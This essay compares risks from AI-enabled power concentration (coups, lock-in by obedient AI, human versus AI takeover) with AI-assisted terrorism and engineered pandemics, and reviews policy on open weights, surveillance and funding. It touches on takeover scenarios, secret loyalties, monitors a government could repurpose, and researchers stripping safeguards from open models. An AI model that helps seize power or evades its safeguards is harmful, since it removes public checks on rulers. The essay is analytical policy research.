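If only deaths count, the epidemic is worse than the 30-year dictatorship. Including freedom requires deciding how much it is worth. If each victim of the epidemic loses 40 years, 100 million years of life are lost. The dictatorship takes away about 10 billion years of political freedom, so it is worse if losing that freedom makes a year of life more than about 1% less valuable. Many people would value freedom that highly, given how many have risked their lives for the vote. A coup in China would do less harm by this measure, because people there already have no vote on who leads the country.

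Neither the epidemic nor the 30-year dictatorship matters much in the long run if the world recovers from it. The case for ranking power concentration first therefore relies heavily on the claim that a bad ruler could stay in power for a very long time.

### Who would end up in charge?

People who seize power are unrepresentative of humanity. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, examine four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating people without scruple), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and lack of guilt) and sadism. They see these traits in Hitler, Stalin, Mao and many other dictators. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. According to Albert Speer, Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the July 1944 plotters dying.

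Machiavellian and narcissistic people are often obsessed with gaining power, so they probably try harder to get it. Suppose that one in a hundred of the people who could seize a country has these traits to an extreme degree, and that such people are ten times as likely as the others to try. They would then make about one in eleven attempts. That is a frightening share for a position with no checks on it, but more ordinary people would make the other ten in eleven.

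The list of dictators is weaker historical evidence than it seems. Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better than personality does. They also name autocrats who used their power comparatively well, including Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Juan Carlos of Spain. But a leader's character plausibly matters more when nobody can overrule him, and screening for it would be difficult because the most dangerous people have enough self-control to hide it and can lie on a questionnaire.

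How a group gains power also matters. A violent coup selects for ruthlessness more strongly than the gradual economic changes Hadshar describes, in which some people may gain power simply because they own shares in the right companies.

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI one, though he isn't certain. He argues that developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest and can watch them closely during training, whereas evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it. He accepts that an AI that seized power would be one whose training had at least partly failed, and that future systems may be trained more to be productive than to be kind. But he thinks a human usurper would be more likely to act out of sadism or revenge.

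A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had earlier concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover. The essay doesn't compare either kind of takeover with terrorism. It matters here mainly because it raises the possibility that a sadist with advanced technology and nobody to stop him could make the future worse than no future at all.

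### How have tyrannies ended?

Dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, the public revolted, his allies deserted him or a foreign power defeated him. AI could weaken all four checks.

Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years and chose Juan Carlos as his successor, expecting him to preserve the regime. After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos helped dismantle the regime instead, and Spaniards voted in free elections within two years. An AI system that reliably carried out Franco's intentions would have kept the regime going. 80,000 Hours worries that a government run by AI could preserve a dead dictator's values permanently.

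Revolts and desertions would also lose most of their effect if machines did the work and the fighting. Foreign rivals would then be the main remaining threat to the regime. Hadshar told Qureshi that other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and that the Soviet Union lost a long and visible competition with countries that ran things differently. A single power that dominated the world would face neither threat. Even if several powers remained, they might use AI to enforce a permanent deal to keep their own territory and leave each other alone. Hadshar isn't sure that such a deal will be technically possible.

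A coup in one country would not remove competition from other countries. A dictator in the United States would still have to contend with China, and might eventually lose to it if his rule made his own country weaker or poorer. To become permanent, his regime would probably have to dominate the world or reach a lasting deal with the remaining powers.

### Could a regime last for millions of years?

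Lock-in is a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to reverse. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest technical argument that AI could produce it. The paper concludes that advanced AI would allow an institution to preserve a detailed set of values and pursue them competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

Human institutions drift because people forget, die and reinterpret what the founders wanted. An institution run by AI could store the founders' values digitally and use AI systems to apply them to new situations. It might also keep a digital copy of a founder's mind to consult. Copies of these systems in different places could check one another for errors, and if one began to drift, the others could restore it to an earlier state. If the institution also had overwhelming military and economic power, nobody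 else could overthrow it.

The storage problem is the easiest to solve. Suppose nine archives each hold a copy of the values, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in any year. Once a year the archives compare copies and replace any that differ from the majority. The original is lost only if at least five copies fail in the same year. If failures are independent, the chance of that is about 126 × 0.001⁵, or one in eight trillion, per year.

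But the failures may not be independent. If the AI misunderstood the founder on the first day, all nine archives would preserve the misunderstanding. A saboteur with access to every archive could also change them all at once.

The economist Robin Hanson is much more doubtful about lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he observes that people's values change during their lives, and that software, although it never dies, often changes its values and "consistently rots". He thinks permanent rule comes close to happening only if a single AI suddenly becomes far more capable than everything else, and he is sceptical of that scenario. Even Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

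Software tends to decay because the world around it changes and programmers have to keep altering it. A regime that dominated the world might nearly halt technological change, but one with rivals would have to keep redesigning its AI to stay competitive, and each redesign could change the AI's values.

Obedience also works against lock-in while the ruler is alive. An obedient AI does what its controller currently wants, so if he changes his mind, the regime changes too. To fix his values forever, he would have to give up the power to change the AI's orders, which someone who has just seized absolute power may not want to do. If he keeps that power, the future depends on how long he lives and who inherits control of the AI. A ruling group also has to stay united, because two factions with equal authority could order the same AI to arrest each other. The group could have AI enforce rules for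 settling disputes, but its members would have to agree on the rules first.

A change of ruler would do little for everyone else. If a hundred dictators with very different values ruled one after another, no set of values would be locked in, but the public would be powerless throughout.

A regime can also last a very long time without being invulnerable. If it has a 1% chance of losing power each year, it has a 37% chance of surviving for a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of surviving for a thousand years. If AI cut the annual risk to 0.01%, the chance of surviving for a thousand years would rise to 90%. A 37% chance of lasting a million years would require an annual risk of one in a million. A thousand-year dictatorship is therefore much more plausible than a permanent one, and it would still be one of the worst events in history.

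### Would a secure ruler be kinder?

Dictators repress people largely because they are afraid of losing power. 80,000 Hours suggests that a ruler who was certain to keep power would have no rational reason to ban free speech or torture dissidents. Davidson similarly argues that callous people often treat others badly to get something they want, but a ruler with very advanced technology would already have most of what they wanted.

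Generosity would also cost a ruler very little. If AI made the world economy a hundred times larger, 1% of it would give everyone else as much as the whole world has today. And if one country held all the power, there could be no great-power war and no rival to race against in developing AI. 80,000 Hours also considers that a ruler might have taken power reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI. It doesn't find any of these arguments particularly compelling, but it thinks they deserve some weight.

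Good advice might prevent some disasters. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. An honest AI could have told Mao that the figures were false, but it could not have made him care, and he punished people who brought him bad news.

Until his power is secure, a ruler also has every reason to spy on people and arrest them, and his rivals know they may be about to lose everything. 80,000 Hours expects this to make powerful people more willing to take dangerous risks. The world might therefore have to get through a war or a reckless AI race before reaching the peace that a single ruler could provide.

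Rulers who are safe from their subjects don't always treat them kindly. Leopold II of Belgium had little to fear from the people of the Congo, but his agents killed and mutilated them to make them collect rubber, while Belgians at home had a parliament and courts. A ruler with robots would not need forced labour, so he would lack Leopold's motive, but he might still want people's land or dislike their religion.

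Most rulers are not like Leopold, and modest generosity might be enough to keep people comfortable. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, this earns $800 billion a year, of which they give away about $50 billion, or 6%. If a ruler gave away 6% of an economy a hundred times larger than today's, that would be six times current world output, and people could live very well on it. But long-run value also depends on what the ruler does with the other 94%.

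### Could AI teach a dictator good values?

Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of possible futures would achieve most of the value the future could hold. They do not share the optimistic view that advice from a superintelligent AI would lead almost anyone to work out what is good and pursue it, though a surprising number of people who read their drafts held it. If that view were right, even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing an excellent future.

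Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the ruler would ask an AI whether his values are mistaken. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve what they already want. Even if an AI told the ruler that his values were mistaken, he might not understand why. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

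Wealth might make a ruler more altruistic, because most people eventually run out of things to buy for themselves. But some selfish wishes have no limit. He might want ever more galaxies or shrines to himself, or thousands of blissful copies of himself.

Philosophy may not help either. If there are objective moral truths, they could be so strange that the ruler would understand them and still not care. If there are none, his reflections would start from his own preferences, and there is no obvious reason he would reach the same conclusions as other people.

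A single ruler's mistakes about beings who can't object would be especially hard to correct. Groups that faced discrimination won many of their rights by protesting and striking, but chickens can't do this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. In future, people may also design digital minds that never complain about how their owners treat them. Others can take up the cause of such beings in a free society, but under one ruler they could do so only if he allowed it. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine a world in which the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy.

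These arguments are much less worrying if many possible futures are good. If long, happy lives are nearly all that matters, a moderately kind ruler could provide them without solving any philosophical problems. But if good futures are rare, free societies may not reach one either. MacAskill now thinks that, if humanity survives, the future will on average be only 5–10% as good as it could be. A dictatorship should therefore be compared with a free world that may also waste most of its opportunities.

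### One ruler, a few hundred people or a democracy

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade between people who want different things. If most people care mainly about our own galaxy and a minority cares about filling the universe with happy beings, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the rest. A single ruler would not need to bargain with anyone in this way.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives a simple model of this. In one example, 1 powerholder in 10,000 is an altruist with the right values, who would use vast resources for the best possible purpose. Another 1 in 10,000 is a rival who wants the same resources for something incompatible. Everyone else cares little about distant galaxies, so the altruists and rivals divide those galaxies in proportion to their numbers. The table shows the average share of resources that would go to the altruists at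 these rates.

| People who share power | Average share going to altruists |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 300 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 1 million or more | 50% |

The rates are little more than guesses. The essay's estimates of the share of people who are such altruists range from 1 in 4 to 1 in a million. If it is 1 in 4, a single ruler has a 25% chance of being one, and a dictatorship looks much less bad. The model also assumes that people with different values can trade peacefully and that they differ as much as strangers picked at random. If 300 employees of one AI company seized power together, they would probably have similar backgrounds and opinions, so the outcome might be closer to that under a single ruler.

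A few hundred people who really did disagree could also tell one another when they were wrong, whereas a single ruler might hear only from flatterers and sycophantic AI systems. According to the essay, most of this benefit would come from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred. But adding people makes it more likely that one of them would destroy something enormously valuable, if one person could do so alone. With all its factors combined, the model's best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and 1 million. Forethought suggests that the true best number is probably higher, because the model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who seize it.

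A dominant democracy would have hundreds of millions of voters, well past the point where the model levels off. If the United States controlled the world and its voters controlled the United States, the loss of long-run value might therefore be small. But the loss of freedom would be huge, because about 96% of people live elsewhere and would have no vote. The two measures differ much less for a coup by one person, which is bad on both.

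### Could a pandemic do permanent damage?

The epidemic in Righetti's report would kill about 0.03% of humanity. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, yet the population recovered within about two hundred years. To destroy as much long-run value as permanent misrule, an attack would have to kill everyone or leave too few survivors to ever rebuild.

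It is very hard for a disease to reach everyone. When influenza spread across the Pacific in 1918, the governor of American Samoa closed its ports and nobody there died of it. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to get rid of its rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but the survivors' descendants became more resistant, the virus became milder, and Australia still has a great many rabbits.

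Suppose a virus infected 95% of people and killed 99% of those it infected. About 6% of the world's population, or nearly 500 million people, would survive the disease. That is roughly as many as were alive in 1500. More would die if the food supply and the power grid failed, but probably not all of the survivors.

Some diseases, however, have driven species to extinction. A fungus that infects frogs and other amphibians has wiped out about 90 species, partly because it can live on hosts it doesn't kill. An attacker could also release several diseases at once. In 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about "mirror" bacteria, built from molecules that are mirror images of those in normal life. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria. The scientists thought creating them would take at least ten years and a lot of money, which puts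 them beyond terrorists for now, but AI could reduce the time and money needed.

Estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics vary widely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of one causing extinction or another permanent catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 30. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median specialist gave about a 1% chance that an engineered disease would cause extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 0.01%. These figures include accidents and government weapons as well as terrorism, so the risk from terrorists alone must be lower.

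If anyone survived, they would probably have a good chance of rebuilding. If 1% of today's population were left, or about 80 million people, and their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would be back to 8 billion after about 460 years. Growth in ancient times was far slower, and humanity took roughly 12,000 years to go from a few million people to 8 billion, but even that is short compared with a regime that lasts a million years. The survivors would also have crops improved over thousands of years, metal that had already been mined, and books explaining how to use it.

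A pessimist about recovery can answer that no civilisation has ever lost 99% of its people everywhere at once. The most accessible coal and oil are gone, and many skills are unrecorded and could be lost with the people who have them. A society that did recover might be harsher than ours, and it would eventually face the dangers of AI again. Still, it would have another chance to deal with them, whereas people under a permanent dictatorship might not.

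Extinction would be worse than permanent rule by a kind dictator, because it would kill more people and leave a less valuable future. In the long run, it would be about as bad as a regime that did nothing worthwhile with the future, and better than one that deliberately filled the future with suffering. Someone who doesn't think it's a loss if future people never exist would be less concerned about extinction, but it would still kill eight billion people.

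Misuse that killed everyone could be as bad as permanent misrule, but killing everyone looks harder for terrorists than staying in power permanently does for a dictator. A dictator wants to stay in power and could use all his AI systems to do so. Few terrorists want everyone to die, and one who did would have to overcome people everywhere who were trying to survive.

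## Does preventing misuse concentrate power?

Someone who fears terrorists most will usually want to keep the best AI in a few trusted hands, while someone who fears a dictator most will want to spread it widely. Ranking the two dangers wrongly could therefore waste money on measures against the smaller one that also make the larger one worse.

### Control or distribution

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak describes this as a tension between control and distribution. Control means limiting the best models to governments or trusted parties, restricting open-weight models and keeping AI research secret. Distribution means giving many people access to AI and making governments and companies disclose how they use it. He thinks neither extreme is likely to end well.

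Suppose a company discovers a much cheaper way to train a model with an expert virologist's knowledge. If it publishes the method, a terrorist group might eventually be able to afford such a model. If it keeps the method secret, its rivals may fall so far behind that none of them can check its AI for secret loyalties.

Distribution can also help a repressive government. The government could download an open-weight model and use it to search its citizens' records, and no company could refuse the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

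80,000 Hours accepts that a monopoly on dangerous capabilities would make bioterrorism much less likely, but thinks regulation, international cooperation and better safeguards could reduce the risk without a monopoly. Wider access would also let more people use AI for defence.

### How fear of terrorism could help a dictator

Governments that want to keep AI from terrorists may license developers, merge them into one project or take emergency powers. Each of these could give a few people more power over everyone else.

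A licensing requirement can favour large companies even if officials apply it fairly. Suppose the required safety tests cost $20 million for each model. That adds 2% to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion on training, but it triples the costs of one that spends $10 million. Officials could also apply the rules unfairly, for example by delaying approval for a company that supplies the opposition.

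Legal protections might limit this abuse. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether model weights count as speech, but wants any licensing scheme to include First Amendment protections. There is a precedent in a 1965 US Supreme Court ruling, which required a state's film censors to decide quickly, prove their case and allow prompt court review.

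Merging the leading projects would leave fewer places to guard, but also no close competitors to examine the leader's AI.

An attack could lead to much harsher measures. Barak imagines a terrorist group using AI to cause significant but not catastrophic harm, at a time when many people already blame AI for job losses. The US government panics and stops the general release of all new models, so only the companies' own researchers and the national security agencies use the best AI. China stops publishing its models and starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side is tempted to strike first while it believes it is ahead.

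A ruler can use a small attack to gain a lot of power, as Hitler did in Germany in 1933. On February 27, fire gutted the parliament building in Berlin, and the police arrested a young Dutch communist inside. The next day, at the request of Hitler's government, President Hindenburg signed a decree suspending free speech, free assembly and protection from arbitrary arrest. The decree stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945.

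Democracies can also take emergency powers back. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, the US government secretly collected Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013, and Congress ended it in 2015. But ending it required an insider willing to leak, and an obedient AI would not leak.

Someone who considers power concentration the leading risk from obedient AI still has a good reason to prevent terrorism, because a successful attack could give a would-be dictator an excuse to seize power.

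### If one person could kill millions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the main argument for accepting strong control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A ban on nuclear physics would probably have failed, because scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery. The police could not have collected every piece of glass, and many cities would have been destroyed.

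His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at stopping individuals from doing harm and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

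Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit such an act whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each of them could destroy a city and the police stopped 99% of them, the world would still lose 80 cities, or eight if the police stopped 99.9%.

To show what this level of policing might require, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, it would cost governments less than 1% of world economic output to watch everyone.

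Bostrom recognises that a dictator could take over such a system, and calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". He still sees a case for building it in advance, because it would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. He answers the worry about emergency powers by arguing that a careful project begun in calm times might even reduce the risk of dictatorship, since nobody would then need to build a worse system in a panic.

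If Bostrom's hypothesis is true, ranking power concentration first could lead to disastrous policy. A government might reject surveillance to protect its citizens' freedom, then lose most of its cities to attacks. Most people would probably prefer living under a dictator to dying in an attack.

But his argument depends on a weapon far worse than those in current estimates of AI-assisted terrorism. Killing 15% of humanity would mean about 1.2 billion deaths, nearly 500 times the number in the epidemic Righetti modelled. *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018) is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

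Obedient AI would also make the surveillance system more dangerous than the one Bostrom describes, because a ruler could replace the human officers with AI.

Bostrom doesn't say whether the benefits of strong control outweigh its drawbacks. He calls the hypothesis one reason to favour strong control, to be weighed against other reasons that his paper barely discusses.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, shares much of Bostrom's fear but is wary of his remedy. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls it extreme and suspects there are other solutions. He asks whether people could design surveillance that stops catastrophic attacks and leaves everyone at least as free as they are today, though he has not yet worked out a design. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen,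 yet companies like Apple seem to have done relatively little harm. Most surveillance systems have also had little outside oversight, so there are obvious improvements left to try.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the destructive power AI gives people, whether or not they keep control of it. He doubts that safeguards on AI models can last, because armies and open-source groups will want models without them, and the techniques for building safe models also work for building unsafe ones. He favours strengthening institutions and defences outside the AI companies rather than putting a few people in charge, and with low confidence he includes open-source AI in this work.

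### The 2026 argument over open weights

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban or limits on open-weight models, amid talk of a threat from Chinese AI. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Nvidia organised an open letter against these restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, but Anthropic did not sign.

The letter argues that downloadable models widen access and give users more control over how they use AI. More than 270 organisations had signed it by August 3, according to Microsoft figures in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

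SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it doesn't want a blanket ban either. Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Anthropic and Nvidia both have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

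The best argument for limits is that nobody can undo a release. Nielsen quotes a 2023 study in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues removed the safeguards from an open model. They concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

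Some opponents of a ban also take the danger seriously. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, arguing that China will otherwise dominate the field. danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, wants governments to stop the development of more powerful AI, but says they can do this without banning open weights. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models. The post is mainly about AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it, so it does little to address the worry about bioweapons.

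*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) and *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security, both connect limits on open weights with national sovereignty. A country without a leading AI company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, and no foreign company or president can switch it off.

An American ban on open-weight models would probably do little to stop terrorists, because the best ones are Chinese and terrorists could still download them. Newspapers and small companies would be more likely to obey the ban. An agreement with China to keep the most dangerous weights private would do far more against terrorism, but those models would then belong to a few companies and two powerful governments.

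### Sharing access with several vetted parties

When wide access would be unsafe, 80,000 Hours suggests giving the most capable AI to several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors. These parties could then investigate a president or an AI company using tools as good as their target's.

Each extra party makes it more likely that someone will discover a plot, but also that someone will let the model leak. Suppose each party has a 20% chance of discovering a chief executive's plot and a 1% chance of letting terrorists obtain the model.

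| Parties with access | Chance that at least one discovers the plot | Chance that the model leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 5 | 67% | 5% |
| 20 | 99% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |

The first few parties given access to the model provide most of the benefit, while the risk of a leak keeps growing as more are added. The percentages are invented, and real parties might all miss the same evidence. But if the pattern is right, a legislature, a few courts and some independent auditors could provide most of the oversight without giving the model to thousands of people.

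The company could reduce the risk of a leak by letting these parties use the model on its own computers. But the company might then see an investigator's questions or alter the answers, so anyone investigating it would need a rival's model or a separate copy.

This arrangement would fail if the president chose the parties and left out his opponents, or if his allies in the legislature didn't want to investigate him.

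### Helping defenders first

Companies can also give defenders early access to a dangerous model, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing. Barak thinks cybersecurity policy should put at least as much effort into helping defenders as into blocking attackers. Many hospitals and city governments can't afford round-the-clock security staff, but AI could install their updates and watch for intruders.

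The same work could make it harder for a plotter to hack an army's weapons, but it would not protect against a president who already commands them. Early access also gives the chosen organisations a temporary advantage, and they could also use the model to find flaws to exploit rather than fix.

Biological defence has fewer political drawbacks. Protective equipment, faster vaccines and early detection of new viruses would also help against natural pandemics, and none of them would give a ruler much power over his opponents.

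Fire shows that a society can live with a danger that almost anyone can cause. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014, when fires caused $55 billion in losses. Much of that protection is built into ordinary buildings and doesn't require surveillance. But he warns that strong defences in most fields won't save us if defence proves too difficult in just one.

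### Narrow restrictions

Barak wants governments and companies to aim restrictions at specific, measurable risks. For example, a company might block its model from helping people engineer viruses but let the public use it for everything else.

Restrictions on equipment can be narrower still. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. A president who controlled those companies could obstruct biologists, but he couldn't use DNA machines to write propaganda or find dissidents, as he could with AI if he controlled everyone's access to advanced systems.

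Narrow rules can come too late. AI matched expert virologists on a test years before most forecasters expected. If developers publish a model's weights before anyone measures a danger, a later restriction can't bring the weights back. Officials may also keep adding restrictions until the rules are no longer narrow. Legislators could limit this by making each restriction expire after a year unless the regulator produced new evidence for it.

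Monitoring might make it safer to release models widely. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who wants to use an American model. If the worst that can happen is a refusal, he may as well try. If the company might detect him and expose the whole plan, he has much more to lose.

But monitoring also lets companies read what their customers write. Barak would let only AI monitors see the conversations, with strict limits on what they could report and how long they could keep data. This would protect customers only as long as nobody changed the limits. A government that took over the monitors could tell them to report its critics.

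### Several companies or one shared project

If several competing companies followed common rules, none of them would have exclusive access, and each could help a government examine the others' AI. The rules could require every company to protect its weights and refuse help with bioweapons. But a terrorist needs only one careless company, and competition gives companies a reason to spend less on safety. A regulator strong enough to prevent this would also have power over every developer, which a president could abuse.

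In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill study a different arrangement, in which several countries share a single project. Their model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5%, so it had to persuade some European members. Private companies competed for contracts to build the technology, and within five years the network covered the world. Hadshar and MacAskill leave open whether centralising AI development would be a good idea.

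In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill tentatively supports a project in which nine founding countries would develop the most advanced AI together and ban the training of such systems outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Leaders of all nine countries could shut down the data centres, and no one could unlock the stored weights without the consent of six countries.

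The project would guard against misuse with one set of safeguards and very strong security. It would also guard against power concentration by making it harder for one country to control the most advanced AI. MacAskill thinks that the other members would insist on checks because each would fear losing its power, and that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators.

Half the data centres would still be in the United States, where a president could send troops to seize them. If the seized computers were already running the model, splitting up the stored weights wouldn't help much, so the other leaders would have to shut the computers down in time.

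One of MacAskill's main doubts is that a single project might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. The nine founders he proposes would also exclude most of the world's population. He calls this unjust but thinks the arrangement may be the only feasible way to give other countries a real say.

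## Where would more work reduce risk most?

Someone convinced that power concentration is the larger risk still has to decide where the next researcher or million dollars should go. That decision depends on how much of each risk the extra work would remove.

Suppose power concentration were a fifth as serious as misuse, and the world spent $20 million a year on reducing it and $1 billion on reducing misuse. Suppose also that every doubling of spending removed 5% of a risk. Another $20 million would double the spending on power concentration and remove 5% of that risk, which is equivalent to 1% of the misuse risk. Spent on misuse, the same $20 million would raise spending by 2%, or about 0.03 of a doubling, and remove about 0.14% of the misuse risk, so the money would reduce risk about seven times as much if it went to power concentration.

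This result depends on doubled funding being equally useful in both fields. If nobody knew how to prevent a seizure of power, and doubling the funding removed only 0.5% of that risk, the money would do slightly more good against misuse. So neglect is a reason to work on a problem only if there is useful work to do on it.

### How much money and how many people?

80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration in September 2025, fewer of them full-time, and one public grant programme of $4 million, though more funding was available privately. The $4 million matches a programme described in the Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, which supported 13 projects. Few of the projects it describes deal directly with a seizure of state power. In one, journalists will track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. Another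 will fund research on safeguards for open-weight models, which is at least as relevant to terrorism as to a seizure of power.

The main new funding in 2026 came from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on July 2, offered grants, typically of $100,000 to $2 million a year, in twelve areas, including secret loyalties, autonomous weapons and the oversight of government AI. It also offered support to people moving into the field. The request gives no total, but ten grants of $1 million would add up to two and a half times the Future of Life Institute's programme.

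Longview could afford much more. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of donors, forecasts that it will direct about $350 million to AI safety in 2026, up from $60 million in 2025, and that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, will direct $1 billion. These are rough guesses and cover all of AI safety. Finding people may be harder than finding money. Formation Research, which won one of the Future of Life Institute's grants, says in *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* that it works on the topic partly because very few others do.

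Biosecurity gets far more money, though most of it is not specifically for deliberate attacks. According to the *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) from ASPR, the US government's health preparedness agency, Congress provided $6.7 billion in the 2025 financial year for vaccines, drugs, tests and related work. The lines for anthrax, botulism, smallpox, Ebola and Marburg, which the plan groups together as potential weapons, add up to at least $800 million, or about 12% of the total. More than $300 million of that is for Ebola and Marburg, which also cause natural outbreaks. The plan leaves out military programmes.

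The same plan estimates that the agencies need $66.9 billion over five years. It assigns $7.3 billion of this to agents linked to deliberate attack and $21.5 billion to emerging diseases, mainly pandemic influenza. Another $22.5 billion is for work that would help against many threats, so the budget doesn't divide neatly between natural and deliberate ones.

Federal health agencies are unlikely to get the funding they say they need. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that they want $53.5 billion for 2027 to 2029 but would receive $20 billion if funding stayed flat. For the 2027 financial year, ASPR (2026) asked Congress for $3.34 billion, down from $3.69 billion the year before, and proposed ending a $240 million programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies.

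Private donors concentrate more on engineered diseases. Coefficient Giving expected to make more than $100 million in biosecurity grants in 2026, and its call for proposals focused on engineered threats. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba writes that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million in grants by June. However, engineered pandemics are only one of the four areas those grants cover.

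| Source of money | Amount | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| US health agencies, 2025 | $6.7 billion | Medical defences against all health emergencies |
| Part of that for likely weapons | At least $0.8 billion | Anthrax, botulism, smallpox, Ebola and Marburg |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $100 million | Biosecurity, especially engineered threats |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | Over $130 million | Four areas, including engineered pandemics |
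| Future of Life Institute | Up to $4 million | AI-driven power concentration, broadly defined |
| Longview Philanthropy, 2026 | $0.1–2 million a year for a typical grant | Extreme power concentration |

Comparing only philanthropic funding is fairer, because a donor can do little about what Congress spends. Comparing the whole American health budget with the Future of Life Institute's programme makes the gap look enormous. If Longview's grants came to $10–20 million, donors would still be giving at least five times as much to biosecurity, but not hundreds of times as much.

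Within biosecurity, prevention may be the neglected part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* describes an analysis of more than $36 billion in American spending, of which only 2% went to stopping other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. That figure is almost twenty years old, but the 2026 plan is also for treating and vaccinating people, not for stopping attackers.

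### Don't courts and journalists already do this?

Judges, legislators, reporters and democracy groups have resisted concentrated power for centuries, and they far outnumber the few dozen people 80,000 Hours counts. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this and includes only people who work on the part of the problem that AI creates. Donors have also begun to pay established groups to study AI. In May 2026 Humanity AI, a fund shared by several foundations, announced more than $18 million in grants for work that includes protecting democratic institutions and strengthening journalism.

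If all these people count as working on power concentration, it is not neglected. But then police forces, intelligence agencies and hospitals should count as working on misuse. For both risks, it is more useful to ask how much the existing work would help once AI is involved.

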